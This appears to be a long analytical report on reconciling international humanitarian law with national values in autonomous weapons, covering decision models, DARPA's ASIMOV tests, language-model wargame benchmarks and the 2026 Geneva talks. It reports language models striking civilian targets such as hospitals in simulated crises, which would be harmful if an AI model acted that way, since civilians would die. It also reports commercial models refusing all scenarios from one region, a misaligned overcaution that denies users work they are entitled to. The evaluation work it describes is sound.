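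Nothing guarantees that they do. The table assumes that a soldier's death is equally bad on both views. Someone who holds the Triple view might think that all these deaths matter more, or less, than they do on the Equal view. Let k be the number of Equal units in one Triple unit. Firing the missile then has an expected loss of 0.96 + 1.44k, and holding fire has an expected loss of 1.2 + 0.8k. The drone should hold fire if k is above 0.375 and fire the missile if it is below. Neither view determines k, so the minister has replaced one unexplained weight with another.

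One proposed repair is to rescale the views so that their values have equal variance across the options, which gives each view equal influence before the credences are applied. Here k would be about 0.28, and the drone would fire the missile. The aim is fairness between views, a better reason for using variance than the entropy method has. But k then depends partly on how bad the bomb is, even though both views reject it.

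Views that allow no trade-offs create a worse problem. If the minister gives a credence of even 0.01 to a view on which killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, the drone can never fire where a civilian might die. If another view makes it infinitely bad to abandon a compatriot, the sum is undefined.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2009, drawing on work with Ord. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the credence given to it. The delegates bargain over policy as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide each question, which gives a majority a reason to compromise, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

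Suppose the parliament has to set rules for two kinds of convoy that the drone meets equally often. One kind passes a hospital, as before. The other passes a farmhouse, where the missile would kill 0.6 civilians on average.

| Place | Gain from firing, on the Equal view | Loss from firing, on the Triple view |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Farmhouse | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Equal delegates hold 60 per cent of the seats, so they expect a 60 per cent chance of firing at both the farmhouse and the hospital. That is worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 to them and is a loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the Triple delegates. If the two sides agree to fire at the farmhouse and hold fire at the hospital, the Equal delegates get 0.8 and the Triple delegates lose only 0.4. Both sides are better off, and they can reach this agreement without k because each compares only its own numbers.

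This is attractive for a ministry writing rules in advance. It would work less well inside a drone, because the delegates would have nothing to trade over a single convoy, so the Equal majority would fire. The outcome also depends on who sets the agenda and on guesses about how imaginary delegates would negotiate.

### Why moral doubt doesn't discount the law

A weight of δ = 0.5 shouldn't be read as an even chance that national ethics or the law is right, because IHL is not a moral theory. A minister whose state has joined Additional Protocol I isn't 50 per cent confident that the Protocol binds the state. The minister may be unsure whether it would be wrong to drop the bomb and still be quite sure that it would be unlawful, just as a driver may doubt that it is wrong to drive at 50 mph on an empty road without having any doubt about the speed limit. For the same reason, IHL shouldn't get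 a share of the seats in the moral parliament.

The minister could still doubt that there is a moral duty to obey the law in this case. That doubt belongs in the calculation, but it doesn't obviously favour national values. People who distrust their own moral judgment usually have more reason to rely on a rule that others have agreed to, especially when the rule exists partly to restrain governments that judge in their own favour. Someone who is certain that breaking the law would prevent a massacre has a serious argument for breaking it, but that argument depends on their confidence, so the minister's doubt doesn't support it.

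When firing the missile and holding fire are both lawful, moral doubt can properly affect the choice between them. Any rule that puts the law first must separately address doubt about what the law requires.

### Majority votes can contradict each other

A ministry could also put the questions to a vote among allied governments, a panel of officers or several AI models that check each strike. Suppose three voters consider the missile and all agree that the attack is allowed only if the convoy is a military target and the harm is not excessive.

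| Voter | Military target? | Harm not excessive? | Attack allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Voter C thinks the trucks are carrying food aid, but accepts that the harm would not be excessive if they were carrying ammunition. Each voter is consistent, yet the majority votes that each condition is met and that the attack is forbidden. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges in the 1980s. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid it if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all voters and all questions alike.

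A voting system therefore has to give priority to some of the questions. If the drone follows the votes on the two conditions, it fires even though two of the three voters think the attack is unlawful. If it follows the vote on the attack, it holds fire, but the recorded votes on the conditions don't support that decision, because a majority found each condition met. Following the vote on the attack is safer, but engineers could build the riskier rule by accident. If their software takes one majority vote of three models on distinction and another on proportionality, the attack passes both checks.

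Voting on the options can also fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose one ally prefers the bomb to the missile and the missile to holding fire. A second prefers the missile, then holding fire, then the bomb. A third distrusts missiles that steer themselves, so it prefers holding fire, then the bomb, then the missile. Two of the three prefer the bomb to the missile, two prefer the missile to holding fire, and two prefer holding fire to the bomb, so whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another.

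Voting works better when the question is a single number and each ally prefers figures closer to its own. If three allies want V to be 2, 5 and 20, a majority prefers the median, 5, to any alternative. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the ally that wants 20 says 500 instead, the average rises from 9 to 169 but the median stays at 5. A coalition that needs one figure could reasonably use the median as a fair way to settle a disagreement, but that wouldn't show that five civilian deaths are acceptable.

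### Letting the law decide first

Under strict priority, the law determines which options the drone may take, and national values rank only those options, so no one has to justify a weight between the two. If the lawyer has ruled out the large bomb because the missile is feasible and less harmful, the drone may fire the missile or hold fire. A state that counts civilians and soldiers equally would fire the missile. A state that counts a civilian's death as two soldiers' deaths would hold fire, and so would one that bans all strikes near hospitals. A state that puts its own troops far above foreign civilians would fire the missile, because the bomb has been ruled out.

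Alcaraz and colleagues use the term "undercutter" for a fact that cancels a reason instead of outweighing it. For example, if an attack is unlawful, the number of soldiers it would save stops counting in its favour, however large.

A weighted sum can rank every lawful option above every unlawful one if it treats the law as pass or fail. Suppose national values have weight δ and the law has weight 1 − δ. A lawful option gets a legal score of 1 and an unlawful one 0, while national scores run from 0 to 1. A lawful option then totals at least 1 − δ and an unlawful one at most δ. For any δ below 0.5, the lawful option scores higher, and the exact weight makes no difference. The mistake in Kim and colleagues' model therefore lies more in the legal scale than in adding the scores, because the scale allows an attack to be partly lawful and make up the difference with a high score for national ethics.

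Strict priority doesn't remove the need for value judgments. The state still needs a V to apply proportionality and a w (the weight of a civilian's life relative to a soldier's) to rank the lawful options. Strict priority also has three difficulties.

**The legal boundary is vague.** If the missile is not a feasible substitute, the bomb is lawful when V is above about 6.3. If a state's w is below 0.1, its drone would then switch from never using the bomb to preferring it when V rose from 6.2 to 6.4, although no expert could defend a distinction between those two values. Under a weighted sum with graded legal scores, the legal score would change only slightly.

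A state can allow an option only if it is lawful on every reasonable value of V. If those values run from 5 to 10, the bomb is in dispute and is excluded, while the missile, which needs a V of only 1.4, is allowed. If they run from 1 to 10, the missile is also in dispute and the drone holds fire. This rule is stricter than the law clearly requires, and in some cases soldiers will die because the drone did not carry out an attack that would have been lawful.

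**The facts are uncertain.** A filter that admits attacks only on targets certain to be military will admit none, because no classifier can provide that certainty. Any lower threshold lets some mistakes through, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of targets. If each vehicle in a convoy of ten has a 95 per cent probability of being military, and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that all ten are military is only about 60 per cent. The engineers have to decide whether the threshold applies to each vehicle or to the whole convoy. If they apply it to each vehicle, their estimate of civilian harm should include the civilians who may be in misidentified vehicles.

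**Tiny legal risks can outweigh everything else.** An engineer might handle uncertainty by having the drone first minimise the chance of a breach and use national values only to break ties. Exact ties are so rare that national values would almost never affect the decision. The drone would hold fire if the missile had a one-in-a-million chance of being unlawful, even if a thousand soldiers were about to die. It would also choose a flight path with a risk of 0.0010 over one with a risk of 0.0011, however much worse that path was in other respects.

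Part of the answer is that IHL requires commanders to make reasonable judgments, not to be certain. A small chance that a properly verified truck is carrying civilians is therefore not a small chance of breaking the law. So the drone should treat an attack as lawful when the evidence meets the legal standard, without trying to eliminate the remaining risk.

That still requires a threshold, and a threshold for single strikes can allow too much risk over a campaign. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this objection in 2006 against absolute moral rules that tolerate small risks, because two acts can each fall below the limit while together they exceed it. If the state accepts a 1 per cent chance that a strike hits a civilian convoy by mistake, the risk on a single mission may look acceptable. But 1,000 strikes at that threshold would hit ten civilian convoys on average.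 The state therefore also needs a limit for the whole campaign, and someone with the authority to tighten the drones' threshold before the campaign reaches that limit.

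## Measuring whether a system meets either standard

A state can keep its drones within a limit on mistakes only if it knows how often they make them, and it is better to measure this in a simulator than in a war. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been working on such tests since 2024, and other researchers have begun to test language models on IHL. Most of these tests assess legal and ethical conduct together, so a failure can leave it unclear whether the weapon would break the law or only fall short of someone's values.

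### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's call for proposals *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) requested a way to quantify how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. DARPA modeled this on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to grade how mature an invention is. Contractors in the program develop the test rather than the weapon itself.

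Contractors have to break the Pentagon's five AI principles down into things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone checked a no-strike list. The test also has to reflect "military operational values", which include doctrine, IHL, rules of engagement and the commander's intent. These can conflict. If a commander wants a convoy stopped by any means, a drone that fires only a small missile may have followed the law but ignored the commander's intent. If operational values are combined into a single score, the drone could lose points for this.

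DARPA set targets for the tests on two main measures. Coverage is the share of situations that a test can score at all, with targets of 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. Repeatability is how often slightly different versions of a scene get the correct score, with targets of 68 and 95 per cent. But in its worked example of repeatability, DARPA counts only whether the scores agree, so a test that gave every weapon top marks would be perfectly repeatable. Some small changes also ought to change the score, such as moving the apartment block 30 metres closer to the convoy.

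In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with six companies and the University of New South Wales. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis. The plan was for two one-year phases, so a programme that started around then would be ending about now. As of early December 2026, DARPA has announced neither final results nor the start of the second phase, but some teams have published their methods.

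### A number for the law and letters for ethics

Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin, one of the contractors, wrote *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* with Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner. The paper is undated, but its contract number points to the US fiscal year 2025, and its count of 174 parties to Additional Protocol I suggests that it was written before Andorra acceded in June 2025.

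Arkin and colleagues propose a two-part score for each of the five Pentagon principles. The first part is a whole number for compliance with IHL. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it just meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. The second part consists of optional letters for ethical capacities beyond what the law requires.

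| Letter | Capacity |
|---|---|
| A | Double intention: actively reducing civilian harm and accepting the cost of doing so |
| B | Honour: avoiding attacks that are lawful but dishonourable |
| C | Assurance about the justice of the war itself |
| D | Reasoning about context, to help with hard choices such as facing a child soldier |

The scheme's advantage over a weighted sum is that ethical merit can't offset illegality, so a drone rated 0AB is still illegal. The scheme also has no rule for converting letters into numbers, so a ministry choosing between a drone rated 3 and one rated 1A has to decide which it prefers and give its reasons.

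But the two parts of the score overlap. Suppose the large bomb and the small missile are both lawful, and the drone chooses the missile because it would kill fewer civilians. That could count as an improvement on the legal minimum, which raises the number, or as double intention, which earns an A. If it counts as both, the drone gets credit twice for the same restraint. It is also unclear what a legal score for traceability would mean, because the targeting rules don't require a weapon's software to be traceable. Arkin and colleagues explain the numbers only for the principle of responsibility.

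The scores come from an "ethics knowledge graph". Its top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that directly, so the graph divides it into the claims that the weapon follows each of the five principles, then divides those until each is small enough for a simulator to supply the evidence. Safety engineers build similar arguments, called assurance cases, for other dangerous machines.

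The final score depends on three components:

- **Ethical difficulty** describes the mission. Evaluators score it before the simulation starts.
- **Ethical capability** describes the weapon on paper, including its design and its earlier testing. Evaluators score this beforehand too.
- **Ethical activity** is what the weapon does in the simulation, so it can change from one run to the next.

Arkin and colleagues plan to simulate many variants of the convoy mission and to record what the drone detects, how it interprets the scene and how it reasons about attacking. "Test ports" in the software would let evaluators see these intermediate steps as well as the final decision.

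Much of this was unfinished when the paper appeared. Arkin and colleagues label the graph "under development", report no simulation results and give no formula for combining the three components. The formula matters because, if it is an average, excellent design documents could offset a drone's bad behaviour in the simulator, and the legal number would allow the trade-off that the separate letters prevent.

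### Whose ethics the letters record

The letters come from a particular tradition. Double intention is Walzer's principle, and Kasher and Yadlin, who disagreed with him about how much risk soldiers should accept, might not regard an A as an improvement. Chengeta and Manyatera want to judge autonomous weapons partly by whether they make aggression easier, so they would probably require a C. A government that graded its own weapons would presumably give itself a C in every war. A state that forbids its drones to fire near hospitals gets no letter for that rule itself.

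Arkin and colleagues accept that culture and changing times influence which ethical framework people consider appropriate. Their scheme could easily reflect this if each state published its own list of letters and their meanings, so that a buyer would know that a Norwegian A and an Israeli A meant different things. For now, the letters are based on four American researchers' judgment of what goes beyond the law.

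DARPA says the programme aims to test whether weapons can follow "human ethical norms". A press release from Duality AI (2025), which supplies simulation software to two of the teams, describes the aim more narrowly as alignment with "established U.S. military operational values". The narrower description is more accurate. DARPA added a group of outside experts on ethics, law and society, partly to bring in views from beyond the military, but their role is only advisory.

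### A drone that recognised the bystanders

Kitware, another contractor, has made more progress. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that has already produced readiness scores for a simulated drone. The test divides the five principles into 43 attributes and these into 121 behaviours, which it checks with 135 observations. The behaviours cover legal and ethical conduct together, and the test gives no separate score for legal compliance.

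Each observation has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In the example of detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. These conditions make vehicles harder for a drone to detect, but a philosopher would not call that an ethical difficulty, because a choice between two soldiers and one civilian is just as hard on a clear day.

When the drone passes an observation, its score is that observation's difficulty. Each attribute gets the lowest score among the observations the drone passed, along with a confidence figure based on the share of observations it passed. The table shows the paper's worked example, in which one attribute depends on three observations.

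| | First observation | Second observation | Third observation | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass, 30 | Pass, 80 | Pass, 50 | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass, 80 | Pass, 50 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone does worse in the second run, but its score rises because the failed observation no longer lowers it, so the score alone is misleading. The confidence figure does fall, but it weights all failures equally. If a drone passed 134 of the 135 observations and failed only the one on sparing civilians, a simple count would still give 99 per cent.

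Diller and colleagues also report attributes separately, which is how they found the drone's main fault. They sent a simulated quadcopter to find and report targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups. It was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders close by, even in easy scenes, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Better cameras wouldn't have solved the problem, since the drone could already recognise the bystanders.

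The test doesn't establish whether the drone would have broken the law. IHL doesn't forbid every attack near civilians, and a drone that marked the convoy beside the hospital would score badly on this attribute even if firing the missile was lawful. A ministry needs to know whether the drone broke the ministry's own rule about bystanders or IHL's rule on proportionality, because it may waive only the first. Users can also adjust the difficulty tables, so two ministries could give the same drone different scores.

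### Language models in simulated wars

A lawyer can read the rules in the ethical governor. A language model learns its norms from text and feedback during training and contains no list of rules to inspect, so evaluators have to put it in a situation and see what it does.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each model played 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each crisis, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

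Two of the four metrics concern the law. One counts strikes on civilian targets, which violate the principle of distinction, and the other counts strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

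The percentages are shares of runs, not of strikes. In each run, six countries choose three actions a turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices. Even Llama attacked a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of those choices, though that is still far too often for any army. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini made 1.82 times as many in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while Llama made 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe.

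The other two metrics are meant to capture moral risk, using a fixed estimate of civilian deaths for each kind of target. The estimates are based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. One metric is the average over a model's strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and the other is the worst strike in each run. The average can mislead badly. A model that bombs one hospital and 20 bridges averages about 15 deaths per strike, while a model that bombs only railway stations averages 30, so the first looks more humane even though it attacked a hospital. The worst-strike metric correctly ranks the first model as worse, with 210 deaths against 30.

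Drinkall warns that offering so many strikes may have made the models more aggressive, and that the study has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. Human players given the same list might also have bombed a few civilian targets. The study also leaves out most of the duty of precautions, because its casualty estimates are fixed: a strike on a station counts as 30 deaths whatever the weapon or the time of day. All three models are out of date, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

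### Historical battles and a legal checklist

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and legal problems such as human shields and protected buildings added. Each model recommended a course of action. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model respected in the scenarios it did not refuse to answer.

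| Model | Scenarios refused | Compliance | Constraints it mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
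| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop, and so perhaps on a drone. Engineers often fit a model into less memory by storing its numbers less precisely, but this greatly reduced the small models' compliance. Llama 3.2's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent in the most compressed version. A legal review of the full model would therefore tell reviewers little about the compressed copy on the aircraft.

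Most violations seem to have come from overlooking a rule rather than seeing it and ignoring it. When Li and colleagues switched on a reasoning mode in the five models that had one, compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. They suggest telling models to list three IHL constraints before recommending anything, which takes almost no effort.

The three commercial models at the top of the ranking refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' policy filters. A ministry that bought such a model would get a regional policy that IHL does not require and its own government did not choose.

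*WARBENCH* uses "legal" and "ethical" almost interchangeably. Li and colleagues report that compression damages a model's "ethical alignment", but their evidence is the model's compliance with IHL. The compliance score does not measure whether a model would show more restraint than the law requires.

Three of the language models under test also did the marking, using checklists that military lawyers had written. In a check on 27 scenarios, individual models agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average with the checklists and 71 per cent without them. Even with the checklists, the marking has enough error that the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT means little. The gap between the large models and the small ones is much too wide for marking error to explain.

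OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released newer models since. These probably do better, but the scores don't show by how much.

### Knowing a rule and following it

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) is a later test of 21 models, most of them older. It has 519 multiple-choice questions about three American sources: the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Each question has one source, so this test does keep law and national rules apart. But the regulation is mostly about professional conduct. One sample question is about how quickly an official must answer an enquiry about a general's financial disclosure, which has no bearing on how many civilian deaths are permissible in a drone strike.

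GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, with 95.4 per cent. GPT-4o also attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast is plausible because picking the right rule from three options is much easier than following it through 14 turns of a worsening war.

One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can get full marks without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

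### Cases without an agreed answer

Johns and colleagues had several people check a subset of their questions and removed those on which the checkers disagreed. That is sensible for a quiz, but it excludes the cases where a state's values matter most. Li and colleagues included proportionality but turned it into a fixed checklist. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations they found, more than any other kind. The experts whom De Wijze and colleagues questioned disagreed widely about proportionality, so some of these "violations" may only be disagreements with the lawyers who wrote the checklist.

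A better test for such cases would measure a model's values without marking them right or wrong. Evaluators could show a model the convoy repeatedly, with a missile that has a 70 per cent chance of success, and raise the expected civilian deaths until the model stops recommending the strike. If it stops at 3.5 deaths, its V is about 5, because 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. The ministry could then compare that figure with its own. Evaluators could also change the nationality of the patients in the hospital. If V changes, the model weighs civilian deaths differently depending on nationality, and the ministry ought to know that before buying.

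### Testing a nation's own rules

None of these language-model tests gives a model one state's rules and then another's to see whether its decisions change accordingly. A test that did this would need at least two kinds of rule, one stricter than IHL and one that conflicts with it. In the earlier example, where a lawyer has ruled out the large bomb, one model might ignore national rules and always fire the missile, while another might obey every national rule it is given.

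| National rule in the prompt | Acceptable choices | Model that ignores national rules | Model that obeys every national rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire near a hospital | Hold fire | Fires the missile: fail | Holds fire: pass |
| Always choose the option that costs the fewest of our soldiers' lives | Fire the missile or hold fire | Fires the missile: pass | Drops the bomb: fail |

Both models score 50 per cent overall, but they fail in opposite ways. The first obeys the law, though it is useless to a state that wants more restraint than the law requires. The second will commit a war crime if instructed to. Scoring compliance with the law separately from compliance with national rules within it would distinguish the two.

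Evaluators would also need many more scenarios than *WARBENCH* has. If a model committed no violations in 136 independent scenarios, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would mean 22 unlawful strikes in every 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, evaluators would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no violations. Simulators like Kitware's can produce that many, but the result would hold only for scenarios like the simulated ones. DARPA intends to make ASIMOV's tools public, which would let outsiders check them but would also let an enemy look for scenarios that the tests leave out.

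## Who sets the standard: treaty talks, allies, governments and suppliers

Evaluators can test a drone against one state's rules and then another's only if each state has decided what its rules are. Others also influence that decision, because states acting together can change the law, allies can restrict what they do together, and a company can refuse to sell software for some uses.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

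The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

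The parties argued over that verb for most of the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen called for the parties to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

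The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (statement reposted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Campaigners called it watered down. If the aim is a treaty, the campaigners have the better case, because a state that dislikes the result can block it twice, first over its content and then over its legal force. Even without a treaty, the agreed wording could be useful, since a defence ministry can adopt it as its own policy.

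The United States and Russia, the main opponents of a negotiating mandate, gave somewhat different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with IHL. Russia argues that IHL already governs these weapons. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that states should themselves choose the forms and methods of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law.

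During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the same states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members.

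That majority can't make law for the rest, and even a protocol adopted by consensus would bind only the states that joined it. Russia and the United States could therefore have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. But a widely accepted protocol could still change what their allies are allowed to do with them, and over many years it might help to form customary law.

The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that a new instrument must do more than restate IHL, partly because autonomous weapons raise ethical as well as legal concerns. Løvold reports that one text at the conference would instead have had the instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

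The outcome of this disagreement will determine how many national values can become law. Today, a state that forbids its drones to target people is applying a national value. If a binding protocol contained the same ban, every party would have a legal duty to follow it, and a new government could no longer drop it by issuing a policy memo. If the instrument only codifies existing IHL, the ban remains a national choice.

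### Ethics and human control in the draft

The expert group's December 2025 draft required only "due regard" for ethical considerations, but it required a person, under a responsible chain of command, to assess the legal obligations. The wording seems deliberate, since Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists "detangling legal and ethical obligations" among the changes the group's chair highlighted.

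Delegates were still discussing human control in the group's last week. Bonnie Docherty described paragraph 36 of the draft in a speech on 1 September, which Human Rights Watch published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The chain of command would have to ensure that a person could assess both legal compliance and ethical considerations. States would also have to limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. Only a person could change its target and mission parameters, and someone would have to be able to deactivate it.

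Docherty urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the group settled on "control and human judgment". Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Read literally, "control" without "human" might include a filter such as the ethical governor, though Greece's reading excludes that.

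Türkiye accepted the phrase on narrower terms. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. The delegate added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised. On this reading, the drone may attack the convoy without further approval if a commander approved the zone and target type before launch. A state could accept the same text and still require an officer to approve each strike.

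The adopted text is also weaker than some earlier drafts. The December draft allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, but that restriction was gone by the time the Red Cross commented in August. To illustrate the danger, the Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

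So far, the talks have produced a shared vocabulary more than a standard. A ministry can't use that vocabulary to work out how many civilian deaths are excessive, or whether to hold fire beside a hospital.

### Allies bound by different treaties

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. Both treaties went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be much stricter, but it would probably leave close allies with different legal duties.

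The Convention on Cluster Munitions shows how states might handle that. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill people later. Article 1 forbids a party to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, or to help anyone else do so. Article 21 then deals with allies that have not joined:

- A party must make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions.
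- It may still take part in military operations with them, even if they might do things that the convention forbids to a party.
- It may not itself use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons.
- It may not expressly request their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

States disagree about how much the second point permits. Australia and Canada wrote a broad reading into their laws, under which soldiers who help an ally in a joint operation commit no offence merely because the ally uses cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch takes the narrower view that states may take part in joint operations but must still obey the ban on assistance during them.

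The general rule on complicity, article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another only if the act would be unlawful for both. If a treaty bans a weapon for one ally but not the other, the second does nothing unlawful by using it, so any limit on the first ally's help has to come from the treaty itself. But helping an ally attack civilians would fall under article 16, because that is unlawful for every state.

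Suppose a future treaty with an article like this one bans weapons that attack without a person's approval. State A has joined it, but State B hasn't. A's radar detects the convoy and sends the convoy's position over a shared network, and B's autonomous drone uses it to fire the missile. A hasn't used a banned weapon or expressly requested its use. A has probably done nothing wrong on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it may have unlawfully assisted the attack, at least if it knew what the network would do with the data.

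Article 21 assumes that someone requests a strike and someone chooses the munition. In an automated network, there may be no request or choice that a lawyer would recognise as such. The software sends every track to every subscriber, and the best-placed weapon responds. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore need rules on data feeds as well as requests.

The UN group's definition, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together", raises a similar problem. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, processors and weapons, the combination that carries out an attack may change from one moment to the next. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery does not need. Read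 literally, the adopted wording could make one ally's radar part of another's autonomous weapon and subject the radar to a legal review. The group's chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. A government joining a shared network would be wise to ask its partners which meaning they accept.

### The strictest ally's rules or a switch

Allies bound by the same treaties also differ in policy, so they set national caveats that limit what their forces may do. In Afghanistan, for example, some NATO members kept their troops out of the most dangerous provinces. In coalition air campaigns, an officer from each country, informally called the red card holder, can refuse a mission that would break that country's law or policy. The commander may then give the target to another country's aircraft.

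Software can handle caveats in two ways. It can apply every ally's rules to every drone, so that the strictest rule always applies, as in the shared contract that Blycha and colleagues propose. Or it can include a switch that makes each drone follow the rules of the state operating it.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose a coalition has five members, and each forbids a different, randomly scattered fifth of all lawful attacks.

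| Design | Lawful attacks the coalition can carry out |
|---|---|
| Every ally's rules apply to every drone | 33% |
| Each drone follows its own state's rules and keeps its own targets | 80% |
| Each drone follows its own state's rules, but the commander can reassign targets | 99.97% |

If each of the five states independently forbids a fifth of attacks, the first design allows about 33 per cent of attacks (0.8⁵), because all five states must permit each one. The last design blocks only attacks that all five forbid, which is about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵). Real allies often object to the same attacks, which narrows the gap between the designs. If all five forbade exactly the same fifth, every design would allow 80 per cent.

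Switchable settings apply each state's rules to its own aircraft, but they do very little for the civilians those rules were meant to protect. If State A forbids strikes near hospitals, the coalition's software can assign the convoy to State B's drone within a second, so the missile lands in the same place even though State A has kept to its rule. The strictest-rule design prevents this by giving the most restrictive ally a veto over operations to which it may contribute very little.

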